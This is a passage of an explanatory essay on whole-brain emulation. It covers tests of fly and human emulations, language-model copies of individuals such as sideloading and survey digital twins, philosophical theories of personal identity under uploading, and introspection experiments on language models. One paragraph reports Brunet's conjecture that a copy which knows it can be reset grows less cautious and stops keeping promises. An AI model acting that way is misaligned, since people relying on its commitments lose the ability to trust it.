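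Fly brains are also unusually alike. Biologists can find the feeding neuron MN9 or the steering neuron DNa02 in one fly after another, so a modeler can measure a cell in one fly and use the result in a model of another. In the cortex of mice and humans, individuals of a species share the same types of cell, but most single neurons have no counterpart in another individual's brain. Averaging two people's wiring cell by cell would therefore be meaningless.

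This makes the fly an easier but less informative case. A fly model can succeed because it contains what all flies share. When Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, sugar still triggered feeding in the model. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues similarly point out that Shiu's feeding model reproduced an instinct rather than an individual's memory.

### The nearest-match test

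Criterion 5 requires the emulation's activity to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. Even a poor model can pass. In a hypothetical example, researchers give the same thousand tests to Ana, many other people and a model of Ana, and then correlate the scores.

| Compared with Ana's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ana, tested again | 0.95 |
| The average of many other people | 0.89 |
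| One other person | 0.80 |
| The model of Ana | 0.60 |

Suppose also that the model's scores correlate 0.55 with those of the nearest other person, and about the same with everyone else's. The model passes because its correlation with Ana's scores, 0.60, is higher. Yet any stranger's scores would predict Ana's better than the model's do, and the average of other people's scores would predict them better still.

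A stricter comparison removes what people have in common. The researchers subtract the average person's score from each test score and correlate what is left. Ana's correlation with herself is then (0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.75, and a stranger's correlation with her is about zero. If the model's remaining errors are random, its correlation with her is only about 0.13, so it has captured only a very small part of what distinguishes Ana from other people.

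The result also depends on how many brains the judges use for comparison. If they compare the model with Ana and 19 other people, a model built with no information about Ana would still be closest to her about one time in twenty. The other part of criterion 5, which requires the emulation to keep most of the original's memories and skills, is much harder to pass by luck.

### Training an animal before the scan

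A direct test would be to teach an animal something, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knows it. The experiment could run as follows:

1. For each of ten animals, a coin toss decides which of two odors comes with a mild shock.
2. Days later, the experimenters check that each animal avoids the right odor, then preserve and scan its brain.
3. A separate team, which doesn't know how the coins fell, builds an emulation from each scan.
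4. The team presents both odors to each emulation and records which one it avoids.

Guessing would get all ten right once in 1,024 tries on average. The modelers would have to fix their rules in advance and give the emulation no further training, because otherwise they might introduce the avoidance themselves. An emulation that avoided both odors would fail, since it might have copied only a general fearfulness.

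A program that examined the scans and named the punished odor would show that the scans contained the memory. Some of McKenzie's respondents want that evidence before they trust traceability as a sign of good preservation. But the program might identify the odor from a change in the brain that an emulation doesn't use, so only running the emulation can show that the memory still guides behavior.

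As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested an emulation of any species for the memories of the animal that was scanned. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described such a test as future work. Minnick and colleagues taught simulated flies to avoid an odor, but the flies learned this after the model was built, so the memory did not come from a living fly. The fruit fly is still a good candidate because biologists know roughly where it stores what it learns about odors. The main obstacle is that each animal needs its own connectome, and the male fly's took about four years.

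Even a perfect score would be a modest result, because each emulation would have retained only one choice between two odors. A maze with ten two-way turns would test ten choices in one animal, and the chance of guessing every turn correctly would again be 1 in 1,024.

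## Copies of a person's behavior made without a brain scan

A programmer can imitate Ana without scanning her brain. The programmer gives a language model her emails, her diary if she kept one, and her answers to questions if she is still alive, then tells it to reply as she would. The result might convince her friends, but it isn't an emulation, because it contains no model of her brain.

### The personalized Turing test

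A role-fit emulation has to fill a social role. In the most demanding case, it has to pass what Sandberg and Bostrom call a *personalized Turing test*. In an ordinary Turing test, judges chat with a hidden partner and decide whether it is a human or a machine. In the personalized version, the judges know Ana, and the system passes if they can't tell whether she or it is answering.

The roadmap's test is meant for brain emulations, but it examines only the answers. A program would pass if it looked up its replies in a table of every possible text conversation up to a fixed length, with a reply that Ana might give at each point. Such a program would model no part of a brain. Nobody could build the table, since 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30 allow about 10^1477 conversations. A language model needs far less space because people's replies follow patterns and it only has to answer convincingly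 the questions the judges actually ask. If it passed, Ana could reasonably let it answer some of her mail, but the result would provide no information about her neurons.

The test's difficulty depends on the judges. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a score that reflects this. Suppose judges see one answer from Ana and one from the copy, and pick Ana's with accuracy a. Their advantage over guessing is |2a − 1|, and the copy's *indiscernibility* is 1 minus that. If strangers are right 55% of the time, the copy scores 0.9, but if Ana's husband is right 90% of the time, the same copy scores 0.2. Saying that a copy "passed" therefore means little without saying who judged it and for how long.

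Brunet also distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human. He cites an ordinary Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70% of the time when it played a persona, but they were not comparing it with a particular person.

A 2023 experiment came closer to testing whether a model could imitate a particular person. Researchers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked both of them ten philosophical questions. Judges saw Dennett's answer among four from the model. Experts on his work picked the real one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3 and would probably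 fool more of the experts. But the questions also favored the model, since they concerned the subject Dennett had spent his life writing about.

### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary-trained model in their example to invent missing childhood memories because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain (an *information bottleneck*).

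Suppose Ana and another woman, Bea, happen to have written identical diaries. Ana fell out of a pear tree when she was six, and Bea never did. A model trained on the diary has the same input in both cases, so it has no way to answer correctly for both women except by luck. A larger model would have the same problem. If M is the memory, D the diary and A an answer computed from the diary, then

I(M; A) ≤ I(M; D)

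where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the diary reveals nothing about the fall, neither can the answer. The model's general knowledge of childhoods makes its invention more plausible, but no more likely to match what happened to Ana in particular.

The argument establishes a limit but not how severe it is. By the roadmap's estimate, storing the connections in a human brain would take about a billion times more space than a 10-megabyte diary. But much of that information controls things like balance and breathing, which hardly distinguish Ana from anyone else. A memory can also leave indirect traces in a text. If Ana has avoided ladders since her fall, a model might infer an accident from text that mentions this.

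People misremember their childhoods, so an accurate emulation of Ana would also sometimes describe events that never happened. But its false memories should match hers, while the diary model's would be the kind a typical person has.

### Sideloading

One answer to the diary problem is to ask the person for the missing information. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, describe building a language-model copy of a living person and improving it with that person's feedback. They take the term "sideloading" from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. Turchin made a copy of himself using about 300,000 tokens (word fragments) of facts and 800,000 of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries. He put the most predictive facts, such as his age and native language, before less predictive ones, such as the name of his literature teacher. When the copy got a fact wrong, he added more facts, and when it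 sounded wrong, he added a rule or an example of his style.

Turchin got most of his results in only about a month, and the same files can run on better models as they appear. The language model also supplies background that he didn't have to write down, such as what Soviet schools were like in the 1980s.

Turchin and Sitelew write that uploading, sideloading and reconstruction from a person's traces must in theory all converge on a behaviorally similar model. If the data covered how Ana would act in every situation, this would be true almost by definition. But two models can behave the same way through different mechanisms, as the copies of the lamp did. Ana also can't write down what she doesn't know about herself.

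Turchin's own results are far from convergence. He rated his copy 70% correct on facts, 20% accurate on style and personality, and near zero on original insights. He estimates that his files hold about 10% of the memories he could write down, and says the copy does better than that on facts because he knew which questions to expect. It also portrayed him as more vulgar and aggressive than he is, probably because of stereotypes about his age and nationality, and invented memories to match. As the information argument predicts, the model fell back on a typical man of his background where the facts about Turchin ran out or carried too little weight. He and Sitelew presume that the copy isn't conscious. If it claimed to be, that would be weak evidence, because it learned to talk from human writing.

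One man's ratings of his own copy are weak evidence. Studies of survey respondents are more useful because they compare the answers of hundreds or thousands of copies with those the people themselves gave.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. A language model received each person's transcript and predicted that person's answers.

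The study became known for a figure of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and attitudes. This figure is the copies' accuracy divided by the participants' accuracy at repeating their own answers, not the share of answers the copies got right. The raw figures in the second column below come from a revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The other two columns are calculated from them.

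| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the first and last rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program that gave everyone the same answers would score 75% on the measure on which the copies scored 85%. The last column corrects for this, and the copies still do well. Those built from an interview and surveys get two thirds of the way from what a program with no information about the person would score to matching the person's own consistency, so they have clearly captured something individual.

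The copies did much worse at predicting what people do with money. In games such as choosing how much to share with a stranger, copies with all the data, including two hours of talk about the person's life, had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the personal data didn't help. The participants' own repeat choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

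The study also bears on whether enough data about a person would make it possible to predict their answers exactly. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of an interview adds very little. Adding surveys, a different kind of data, helped more. The best result came from training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by adding information about people in general.

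A larger test of individual prediction gave less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used digital twins from a public dataset in which each person had answered over 500 questions. An earlier evaluation had found these twins 72% accurate, or 0.88 when normalized against people's own consistency, according to figures repeated in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). But nobody had compared them with simpler predictors. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

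| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins were no more accurate than copies built from 14 demographic facts. They were somewhat better at ranking people, which the correlation measures, but a correlation of 0.20 is still low. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins varied less than the humans. They also differed from their originals by correctly answering factual questions that the originals got wrong.

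One of the failures suggests that such copies may not behave like people in experiments that weren't in the language model's training data. People tend to stick with whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, which the training data probably described, but not in a new experiment on the same effect.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, although Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Park and colleagues have since overcome one of the failures. Their copies built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, while copies built only from demographics were closer to the generic simulation. So better models and richer data do help, but the questions also differed. Park's interviews contain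 the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten, whereas Peng's studies often put people in situations they had never discussed.

Two other studies also found individuals hard to predict. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built copies from survey answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. The copies improved the match to the group's distribution of answers, especially on stable values, but their ability to predict individuals remained limited. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tried to predict personality scores, warns that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has copied a particular person, because many models stayed close to the population average.

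### A harder test

Surveys test only a narrow range of a person's behavior, and short chats are easy for a copy to pass. Brunet found no published study in which judges interacted with a copy for weeks or months to see when they would notice it wasn't the person. A harder test would cover private memories, new situations and learning over time.

To test *private memories*, the testers can use the coin toss from the animal experiment. Ana watches 20 short films, each with two versions, and a coin toss determines which version she sees. She tells nobody, and the testers keep the results sealed. Weeks later, one team builds a copy from her writings and interviews, and another (if the technology ever exists) builds an emulation from a scan of her brain. The testers then ask the copy and the emulation which versions she saw.

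The coin tosses have no connection with anything in Ana's writings, so the first copy should get about ten right, however well it imitates her. Its chance of guessing all 20 is about one in a million, so if it got them all right, the testers should look for a leak. If the emulation got all 20 right and nothing had leaked, information from Ana's brain must have reached the model. That would be strong evidence that the scan worked, but not that the emulation resembled her in other ways. The testers should also ask Ana the same questions before the scan, because if she remembers only 16 of the films, a perfect score would be suspicious. A few questions about films she never saw would show how readily each copy invents memories.

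For *new situations*, the testers should invent the problems after the teams finish collecting data, and include some that Ana is likely to get wrong. They should compare the copy's answers with those Ana gives on two occasions, and with those of a copy given only her demographics. A copy that matched her answers much better than the demographic one did would have captured habits of hers that carry over to situations the data doesn't cover. But it could do this without a model of her brain if her habits are regular enough to infer from her writing.

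*Learning over time* is the hardest part to score. Suppose Ana and the copy both spend six months learning a new card game, and her family compares how they play and talk about it. Even a perfect copy would come to behave differently from her, because small differences in what happens to them would accumulate. Brunet would therefore ask whether the copy's conduct falls within the range of what Ana might have done, much as Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard does for brain activity. He considers it a mistake to compare a copy with what the original actually did months later. Nobody can rerun Ana's six months to find the range, so the testers would have to estimate it from repeated measurements of her. A copy that stores its experiences only as notes might remember every hand it has played and still not improve as she does.

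Brunet also conjectures that a copy which knows it can be reset will gradually reveal that it is a copy, because it has less reason to be cautious or keep its promises. He proposes an experiment that separately varies whether a copy believes it can be reset and whether its operator actually resets it. If he is right, an emulation made from a perfect scan could also fail the long test, since its operator can restore it from an earlier save.

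## Whether the emulation is the same person

Suppose a team scans Ana's brain and builds an emulation that is accurate, conscious and has her memories. This is a person emulation, but whether Ana herself has survived is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 6c requires the emulation to continue Ana's mind, either as numerically the same person or as what they call a "surviving continuer" of her. It must also be rational for Ana, before the scan, to care about the emulation's future out of self-interest, as she does about her own.

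Things are *numerically* identical if they are one and the same thing, and *qualitatively* identical if they are exactly alike. Two new coins may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. The phrase "surviving continuer" allows for theories on which Ana could survive without being numerically identical to anyone who exists later.

Sandberg and Bostrom note that even an exact material copy of Ana's brain might fail 6c. Chalmers explains why by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. A more detailed scan therefore can't settle whether the emulation is the same person as Ana. The fading qualia argument can't settle it either, since it shows at most that the emulation is conscious.

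### A destructive scan with one copy

In the simplest case, scanning destroys Ana's brain and the team runs one emulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held *psychological-continuity* theories. On these theories, Ana is whichever future being inherits her memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for reasoning in the right way.

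Psychological theorists of personal identity disagree about how Ana's old mental states must cause the new ones for her to survive uploading. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide version of the theory from a narrow one. On the wide version, any causal route is enough, including a scan, so Ana wakes up in the computer. On the narrow version, the route must run through the same continuing brain, so she is dead. Weber thinks the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view. So anyone who cites the popularity of psychological theories in support of uploading may be counting many people who would reject the idea that Ana survives.

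Other philosophers think survival depends on something physical. According to *animalism*, we are biological organisms. Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that a scan may leave an organism unharmed, kill it or scatter its atoms, but it never turns the organism into information and moves it to a computer. The organism was once an embryo, which is not true of the computer. The scan doesn't move Ana to the computer if she is her brain or her whole body, either.

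Olson derives these conclusions from the more general principle that a material thing can replace all its matter over time, as our bodies do, but not all at once. Moving a stone or a dog requires moving some of its matter, so nobody can send a dog by telegraph. If Ana is a material thing of any kind, nobody can send her to a computer as data.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Nautilus quotes as calling uploading "suicide", and her colleague Joseph Corabi object to the idea that uploading could move a person from a brain to a computer. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* quotes them. They argue that the person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without crossing the space between, which would be a very odd way to move. They also argue that uploading would leave a gap in the person's existence, and that material things can't have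 such gaps. Olson doesn't follow their argument for the second claim. He suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because a material thing has to cause its own continued existence. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles seems to be the same watch, which counts against a general ban on gaps but not against Olson's principle, because the parts are the same.

Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location, so nothing has to travel. One way to understand this is to treat a person as a pattern, like the words of a novel, which exist wherever there is a copy. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that Ana could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

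Olson objects that patterns don't change. If someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern hasn't become round. Ana does change, since she falls asleep and wakes up. This is a strong objection to the claim that Ana *is* a pattern. Defenders of uploading could instead claim that she survives as long as something has her pattern, but that is close to the wide psychological theory and gives no new reason to believe it.

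### A scan that leaves the original alive

Now suppose the scan is harmless, like an MRI. Ana gets up and goes home, while an emulation with the same memories wakes up in the computer. Chalmers, who calls his own two versions BioDave and DigiDave, uses this case to argue against uploading:

1. After a harmless scan, the emulation is not the original person.
2. If it is not the original person after a harmless scan, it is not the original person after a destructive one.
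3. So after a destructive scan, the emulation is not the original person.

Premise 1 fits how most people would treat the two. Ana's house and marriage would seem to belong to the woman who went home. Premise 2 is plausible because the computer receives the same data either way, and it would be odd if the emulation's identity depended on what happened to a body in another room.

*Closest-continuer* theorists reject premise 2. They hold that Ana survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That being is the woman who went home if the scan was harmless, and the emulation if it was destructive. They accept that whether the emulation is Ana depends on what else exists.

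Many psychological theorists instead add a *non-branching* clause, which makes Ana's psychological successor Ana only if there is just one. Olson shows that this is awkward, because a harmless scan leaves two successors, so neither is Ana and the scan has ended her existence. If someone scanned her secretly, she would cease to exist without anyone noticing. Making an exception for whoever keeps the original body would mean that material continuity matters after a harmless scan but not after a destructive one, and Olson sees no principled reason for the difference.

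Michael Cerullo rejects premise 1. On his theory of *branching identity*, a person continues wherever her psychological structure does, even in two places at once. In an article for Carboncopies, Wiley applies the theory to a patient who stays awake during a harmless scan. Wiley argues that her stream of consciousness branches, though many people assume that it stays in the old brain and that an unrelated one begins in the computer. If both branches have an equal claim to be Ana, she should care as much about what happens to the emulation as about what happens to the woman who goes home.

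Olson doubts that uploading would preserve everything that matters to him. He imagines kidnappers who scan his brain harmlessly, create an emulation from the scan, and let him choose whether they torture the emulation or the man with his original body. If uploading did preserve everything that matters, he should be indifferent, but he would far rather they tortured the emulation. He isn't very confident in this reaction. People formed their instincts about survival in a world where minds never leave their bodies, so the reaction is weak evidence about a world where minds could.

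### Two copies

A destructive scan could also provide data for two emulations, A and B. Each inherits Ana's psychology in the same way, and each would say that it is Ana. But identity is one-to-one:

If Ana = A and Ana = B, then A = B.

A and B are clearly distinct, because someone could tell A a secret that B doesn't know. So Ana can't be identical to both, and nothing could make her identical to only one of them. Olson then applies this to a single copy. Each emulation got its data the same way the single one did, so if the process doesn't preserve Ana when the team runs it twice, it is hard to see how it could when they run it once.

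Defenders of branching can reply that Ana survives as A and as B without being numerically identical to either, which would make both of them surviving continuers under 6c. They can also keep strict identity by claiming that there were two people in Ana's body all along. On the *temporal-parts* theory, a person is made up of stages spread over time, and two people can share their early stages, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track before they diverge. This is logically consistent, but it makes the number of people in Ana's body before the branching depend on whether the branching later happens.

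Another answer distinguishes a *type*, such as the novel *Moby-Dick*, from its *tokens*, the printed copies. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading loses the token but argues that saving the type may be worth that loss.

Olson adds a puzzle that arises even without a second copy. Suppose two societies own the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica, because it plans a long interrogation and thinks Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would load the same data in the same way, so nothing they do could give one society Wittgenstein and the other a replica. Temporal-parts theorists can accept this. They hold that the computer contains a stage of a being born in 1889 and also of a being that has just begun, and that which of these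 counts as the person depends on how we use the word "person".

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose a single emulation would give Ana everything she wants from survival. Starting a second one in another building wouldn't make the first any worse, but Ana would no longer be identical to it. So she must have wanted something other than identity. Parfit thought it was psychological connection, which he called *Relation R*, so Ana has reason to care about both emulations whether or not she is either of them. As Olson notes, Parfit's arguments presuppose that what matters can't depend on outside facts, such as whether a second copy exists.

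Even an animalist can agree that identity has little practical importance. Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson and David Shoemaker both argue that numerical identity is irrelevant to self-concern and moral responsibility. If they are right, an emulation could meet the second half of 6c but not the first. Gurba disagrees with them, arguing that any account of identity has ethical implications.

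### Gradual replacement

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan might let surgeons replace their neurons one at a time. Weber quotes Chalmers, who calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method".

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement is no safer than scan-and-copy. They assume that both procedures produce the same brain of artificial neurons, atom for atom. They connect the two through an intermediate case, in which artificial neurons are placed beside the natural ones and all take over at once when a switch is flipped. This case differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, since each artificial neuron is perhaps 10 to 100 microns from the one it replaces, while a copy might be across the room. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even a gradual procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second.

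If Ana survives at one end of this series and not at the other, then either there is an exact distance or speed at which she suddenly fails to survive, or there is a range in which the result is partly Ana and partly someone new, although every brain in the series is physically the same. Wiley and Koene find both options indefensible, so they conclude that the two procedures must get the same verdict, and they favor the verdict that she survives.

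They also calculate that the tiny distances from natural to artificial neurons add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometers, and argue that a few more meters should therefore make no difference. This argument is weak because the sum doesn't measure how far the whole has moved, just as a crowd in which everyone takes one step to the left has moved only one step.

Weber argues that the speed of replacement matters. If a garage replaces one part of Ana's car each month, she keeps the same car, but if it replaces every part overnight, she has a new one. He explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. He illustrates this with an imagined object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three steps to become established.

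| Parts replaced per step | Established parts helping to cause the next state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 0% |

According to Weber, therefore, a brain that slowly turns to silicon remains the same brain, while an instant replacement or a copy is a new one. If Ana's survival requires the same brain, she can survive only the slow procedure.

The necessary pace of replacement depends on how long an artificial neuron takes to become established, which nobody knows. In Weber's model, the share of neurons not yet established is that time divided by the length of the procedure. If a neuron needs one second, a replacement lasting an hour would keep more than 99.9% of the neurons established throughout. If it needs 30 days, a 100-day procedure would keep only 70% established.

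Weber has the stronger argument about identical products, because who someone is can depend on the past. Chalmers's twin has the same physical makeup as Chalmers but is a different person. Weber still has to accept either a sharp cut-off or borderline cases, but he replies that we already do so for cars and trees. Corabi and Schneider avoid the problem, because they doubt that Ana would survive gradual replacement either.

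Animalists can allow that Ana survives if an artificial brain replaces hers and her body stays alive. But on their view she is the living body, so she would not go with the artificial brain if technicians later moved it into a robot.

| Theory | Destructive scan, one copy | Original left alive | Destructive scan, two copies | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide psychological continuity, with a non-branching clause | Ana is the emulation | Neither is Ana, unless the theory makes an exception for her body | Neither is Ana | Ana survives |
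| Brain continuity, including narrow psychological theories | Ana dies | Ana is the woman who went home | Ana dies | Ana survives if it is still the same brain |
| Closest continuer | Ana is the emulation | Ana is the woman who went home | Neither is Ana, because they tie | Ana survives |
| Animalism or bodily continuity | Ana dies | Ana is the woman who went home | Ana dies | Ana survives as long as her body does |
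| Branching identity | Ana continues as the emulation | Ana continues as both | Ana continues as both | Ana survives |
| Parfit's view | The emulation has what matters | Both have what matters | Both have what matters | What matters survives |

### What people in the field expect

No test of the emulation could show which row is right, because its brain activity and behavior would be the same whichever theory is true. Surveys can only show how opinion divides. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed preservation practitioners about this question and about memory storage. Between April and June 2025, they invited 46 people who work in the field, known as *biostasis*, and 22 replied. In one question, the researchers asked respondents to imagine an optimal emulation, possibly on neuromorphic hardware, as a way of reviving them. Respondents with no interest in biostasis could answer as someone they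 knew who had signed up.

| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 (59%) |
| Lean toward yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean toward no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 (18%) |

Overall, 73% leaned toward revival and 23% against. The sample is tiny and far from neutral. The researchers found respondents through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. People who doubt that revival is possible are less likely to enter the field, and some who do have careers or money at stake. Several of the researchers work for preservation organizations, and one of them, Cerullo, proposed branching identity. The question also combines revival with continuity of experience, so the answers don't distinguish people who think the emulation would be them from people who think only that it would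 have what matters.

McKenzie and colleagues cite two other surveys with less favorable results. In one, of people interested in cryonics, about half thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. In the other, philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a traveler and builds a duplicate elsewhere; 40.1% called the trip death and 35.2% called it survival. Unlike an emulation, the duplicate is made of flesh, so philosophers who think experience needs living tissue have a further reason to reject emulation as survival.

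### How much an emulation could lose

A real emulation would be imperfect. Suppose Ana's keeps 70% of her memories, and the modelers fill the gaps with typical values.

According to animalist and brain theories, the percentage doesn't affect identity. An emulation made from a scan wouldn't be Ana even if it had all her memories, while Ana with severe amnesia would still be Ana because her body and brain would still be there. Wiley and Koene mention epilepsy patients who have had half their brain surgically removed. Doctors and relatives say these patients survived, and nobody says they only partly survived.

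The loss matters more on psychological theories. At eighty Ana may remember nothing from the age of six, but she remembers being sixty, and at sixty she remembered being forty. Overlapping memories of this kind can link a whole life, so a person can lose a great deal and remain the same person if she loses it slowly. A scan provides only one link, and whatever it misses is lost at once. None of these theories specifies a minimum percentage that must survive. Criterion 5 requires "most memories and skills", but that is a standard for emulating an individual brain, and a psychological theorist could require more or less.

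Closest-continuer theorists also need to set a minimum degree of closeness. Without one, a very poor emulation could count as Ana only because nothing closer to her was left, just as a poor model can pass the nearest-match test.

Parfit considered a series of cases in which one person's memories gradually replace another's. If Bea's memories replaced Ana's in this way, he thought, the question of whether the person is still Ana would become empty at some point, because someone who knew exactly which memories were present would already know everything there was to know. Since psychological connections come in degrees, Ana could reasonably care somewhat less about a 70% emulation of herself than about a complete one.

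Weber suggests that survival may be complete above some threshold and indeterminate below it. People find this hard to accept because they imagine their own survival from the inside, where they either wake up or don't. He argues that this limit on imagination doesn't make indeterminate survival impossible. With the 70% emulation, someone definitely wakes up, but there may be no definite answer to whether she is Ana.

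## What an emulation's statements about itself show

A good emulation of Ana will answer if asked whether it is self-aware, because Ana would. A yes could mean that it has a self and can report its states, that it is conscious, or that it is Ana. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the others at all.

### "I have a self and can report my states"

Any emulation of an adult human brain that can hold a conversation would say this, including a generic one with no particular person's memories. A chatbot might say it too, so the words alone prove little. But researchers could check the claim more thoroughly in an emulation than in Ana, because they can read and change every variable in an emulation and the claim involves only the first two senses of self-awareness, a self-model and introspective access.

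*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists four conditions a report must meet to count as introspective. It must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, meaning it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. The state's influence on the report must be *internal*, so a woman who works out that she is angry by hearing herself shout is not introspecting. The system must also register that it is in the state, and not merely express it. If researchers push a language model toward the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having noticed its own state.

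Suppose researchers find the neurons that store Ana's memory of falling out of the pear tree. In half of 100 trials, chosen at random, they activate those neurons in the emulation. After every trial, they ask the emulation whether a thought has just come to it from nowhere. If it says yes in 45 of the 50 trials with stimulation and 2 of the 50 without, its reports depend on its internal state. The researchers ask whether a thought appeared because an emulation that only blurted out the memory would not be answering that question.

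Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, did something similar with language models. For example, Lindsey obtained a pattern for text in capitals by recording a model's internal activity on a prompt in capitals and subtracting its activity on a control prompt. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Two Claude models from 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. They almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They reported the injection before it had affected any text from which they could have inferred it.

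Other experiments show that this ability is patchy. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), as summarized in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that open-source models can detect that something is odd but often make up which concept it was. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the model Qwen-32B. It normally denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would carry about 3.2 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected. The model's reports carried 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it.

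So the first statement is sometimes true of a language model, though Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. A denial can also be wrong, as Qwen's was. An accurate emulation should introspect about as well as Ana does, so the first statement would be true of it. That statement could still be true of a system that experiences nothing, and Lindsey makes no claim about subjective experience.

### "I am conscious"

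An emulation that says it is conscious is claiming to have experience, which it needs for the third sense of self-awareness, experience of oneself. By definition, only a mind emulation could make this claim truthfully, but any accurate emulation of an ordinary adult's brain would make it. When Ana says she is conscious, processes in her brain cause the movements of her mouth. The emulation copies those processes, so it will say the same thing. Functionalists and integrated information theorists both expect an emulation running on a conventional computer to say this, but functionalists think the statement will be true and integrated information theorists think it will be false.

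Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact. Let C be the hypothesis that an accurate emulation is conscious, N the hypothesis that it isn't, and R its report that it is. Then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | N) × P(N)]

Suppose we start at 0.5 for each hypothesis, and that an accurate emulation would make the report 99% of the time on either one:

P(C | R) = 0.99 × 0.5 ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.5

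The report changes nothing. Someone who started at 0.1 or 0.9 would also stay there.

The emulation's report is evidence about whether the emulation is accurate. Suppose that, before anyone asks, there is a 50% chance that it is accurate, and that an accurate emulation makes a clear report 99% of the time and an inaccurate one 30% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that accurate copying is enough for experience, and, for simplicity, that an inaccurate emulation has no experience.

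| What we learn | Chance that it is accurate | Chance that it is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% |
| It clearly says it is conscious | 77% | 38% |
| Its answer is missing or garbled | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Other tests prove it accurate | 100% | 50% |

The clear report raises the chance that the emulation is conscious from 25% to 38%, but only because it is evidence that the emulation is accurate. If other tests had already proved accuracy, the report wouldn't change the chance of consciousness. Repeated reports couldn't raise that chance above 50%, the probability we gave to copying being enough for consciousness.

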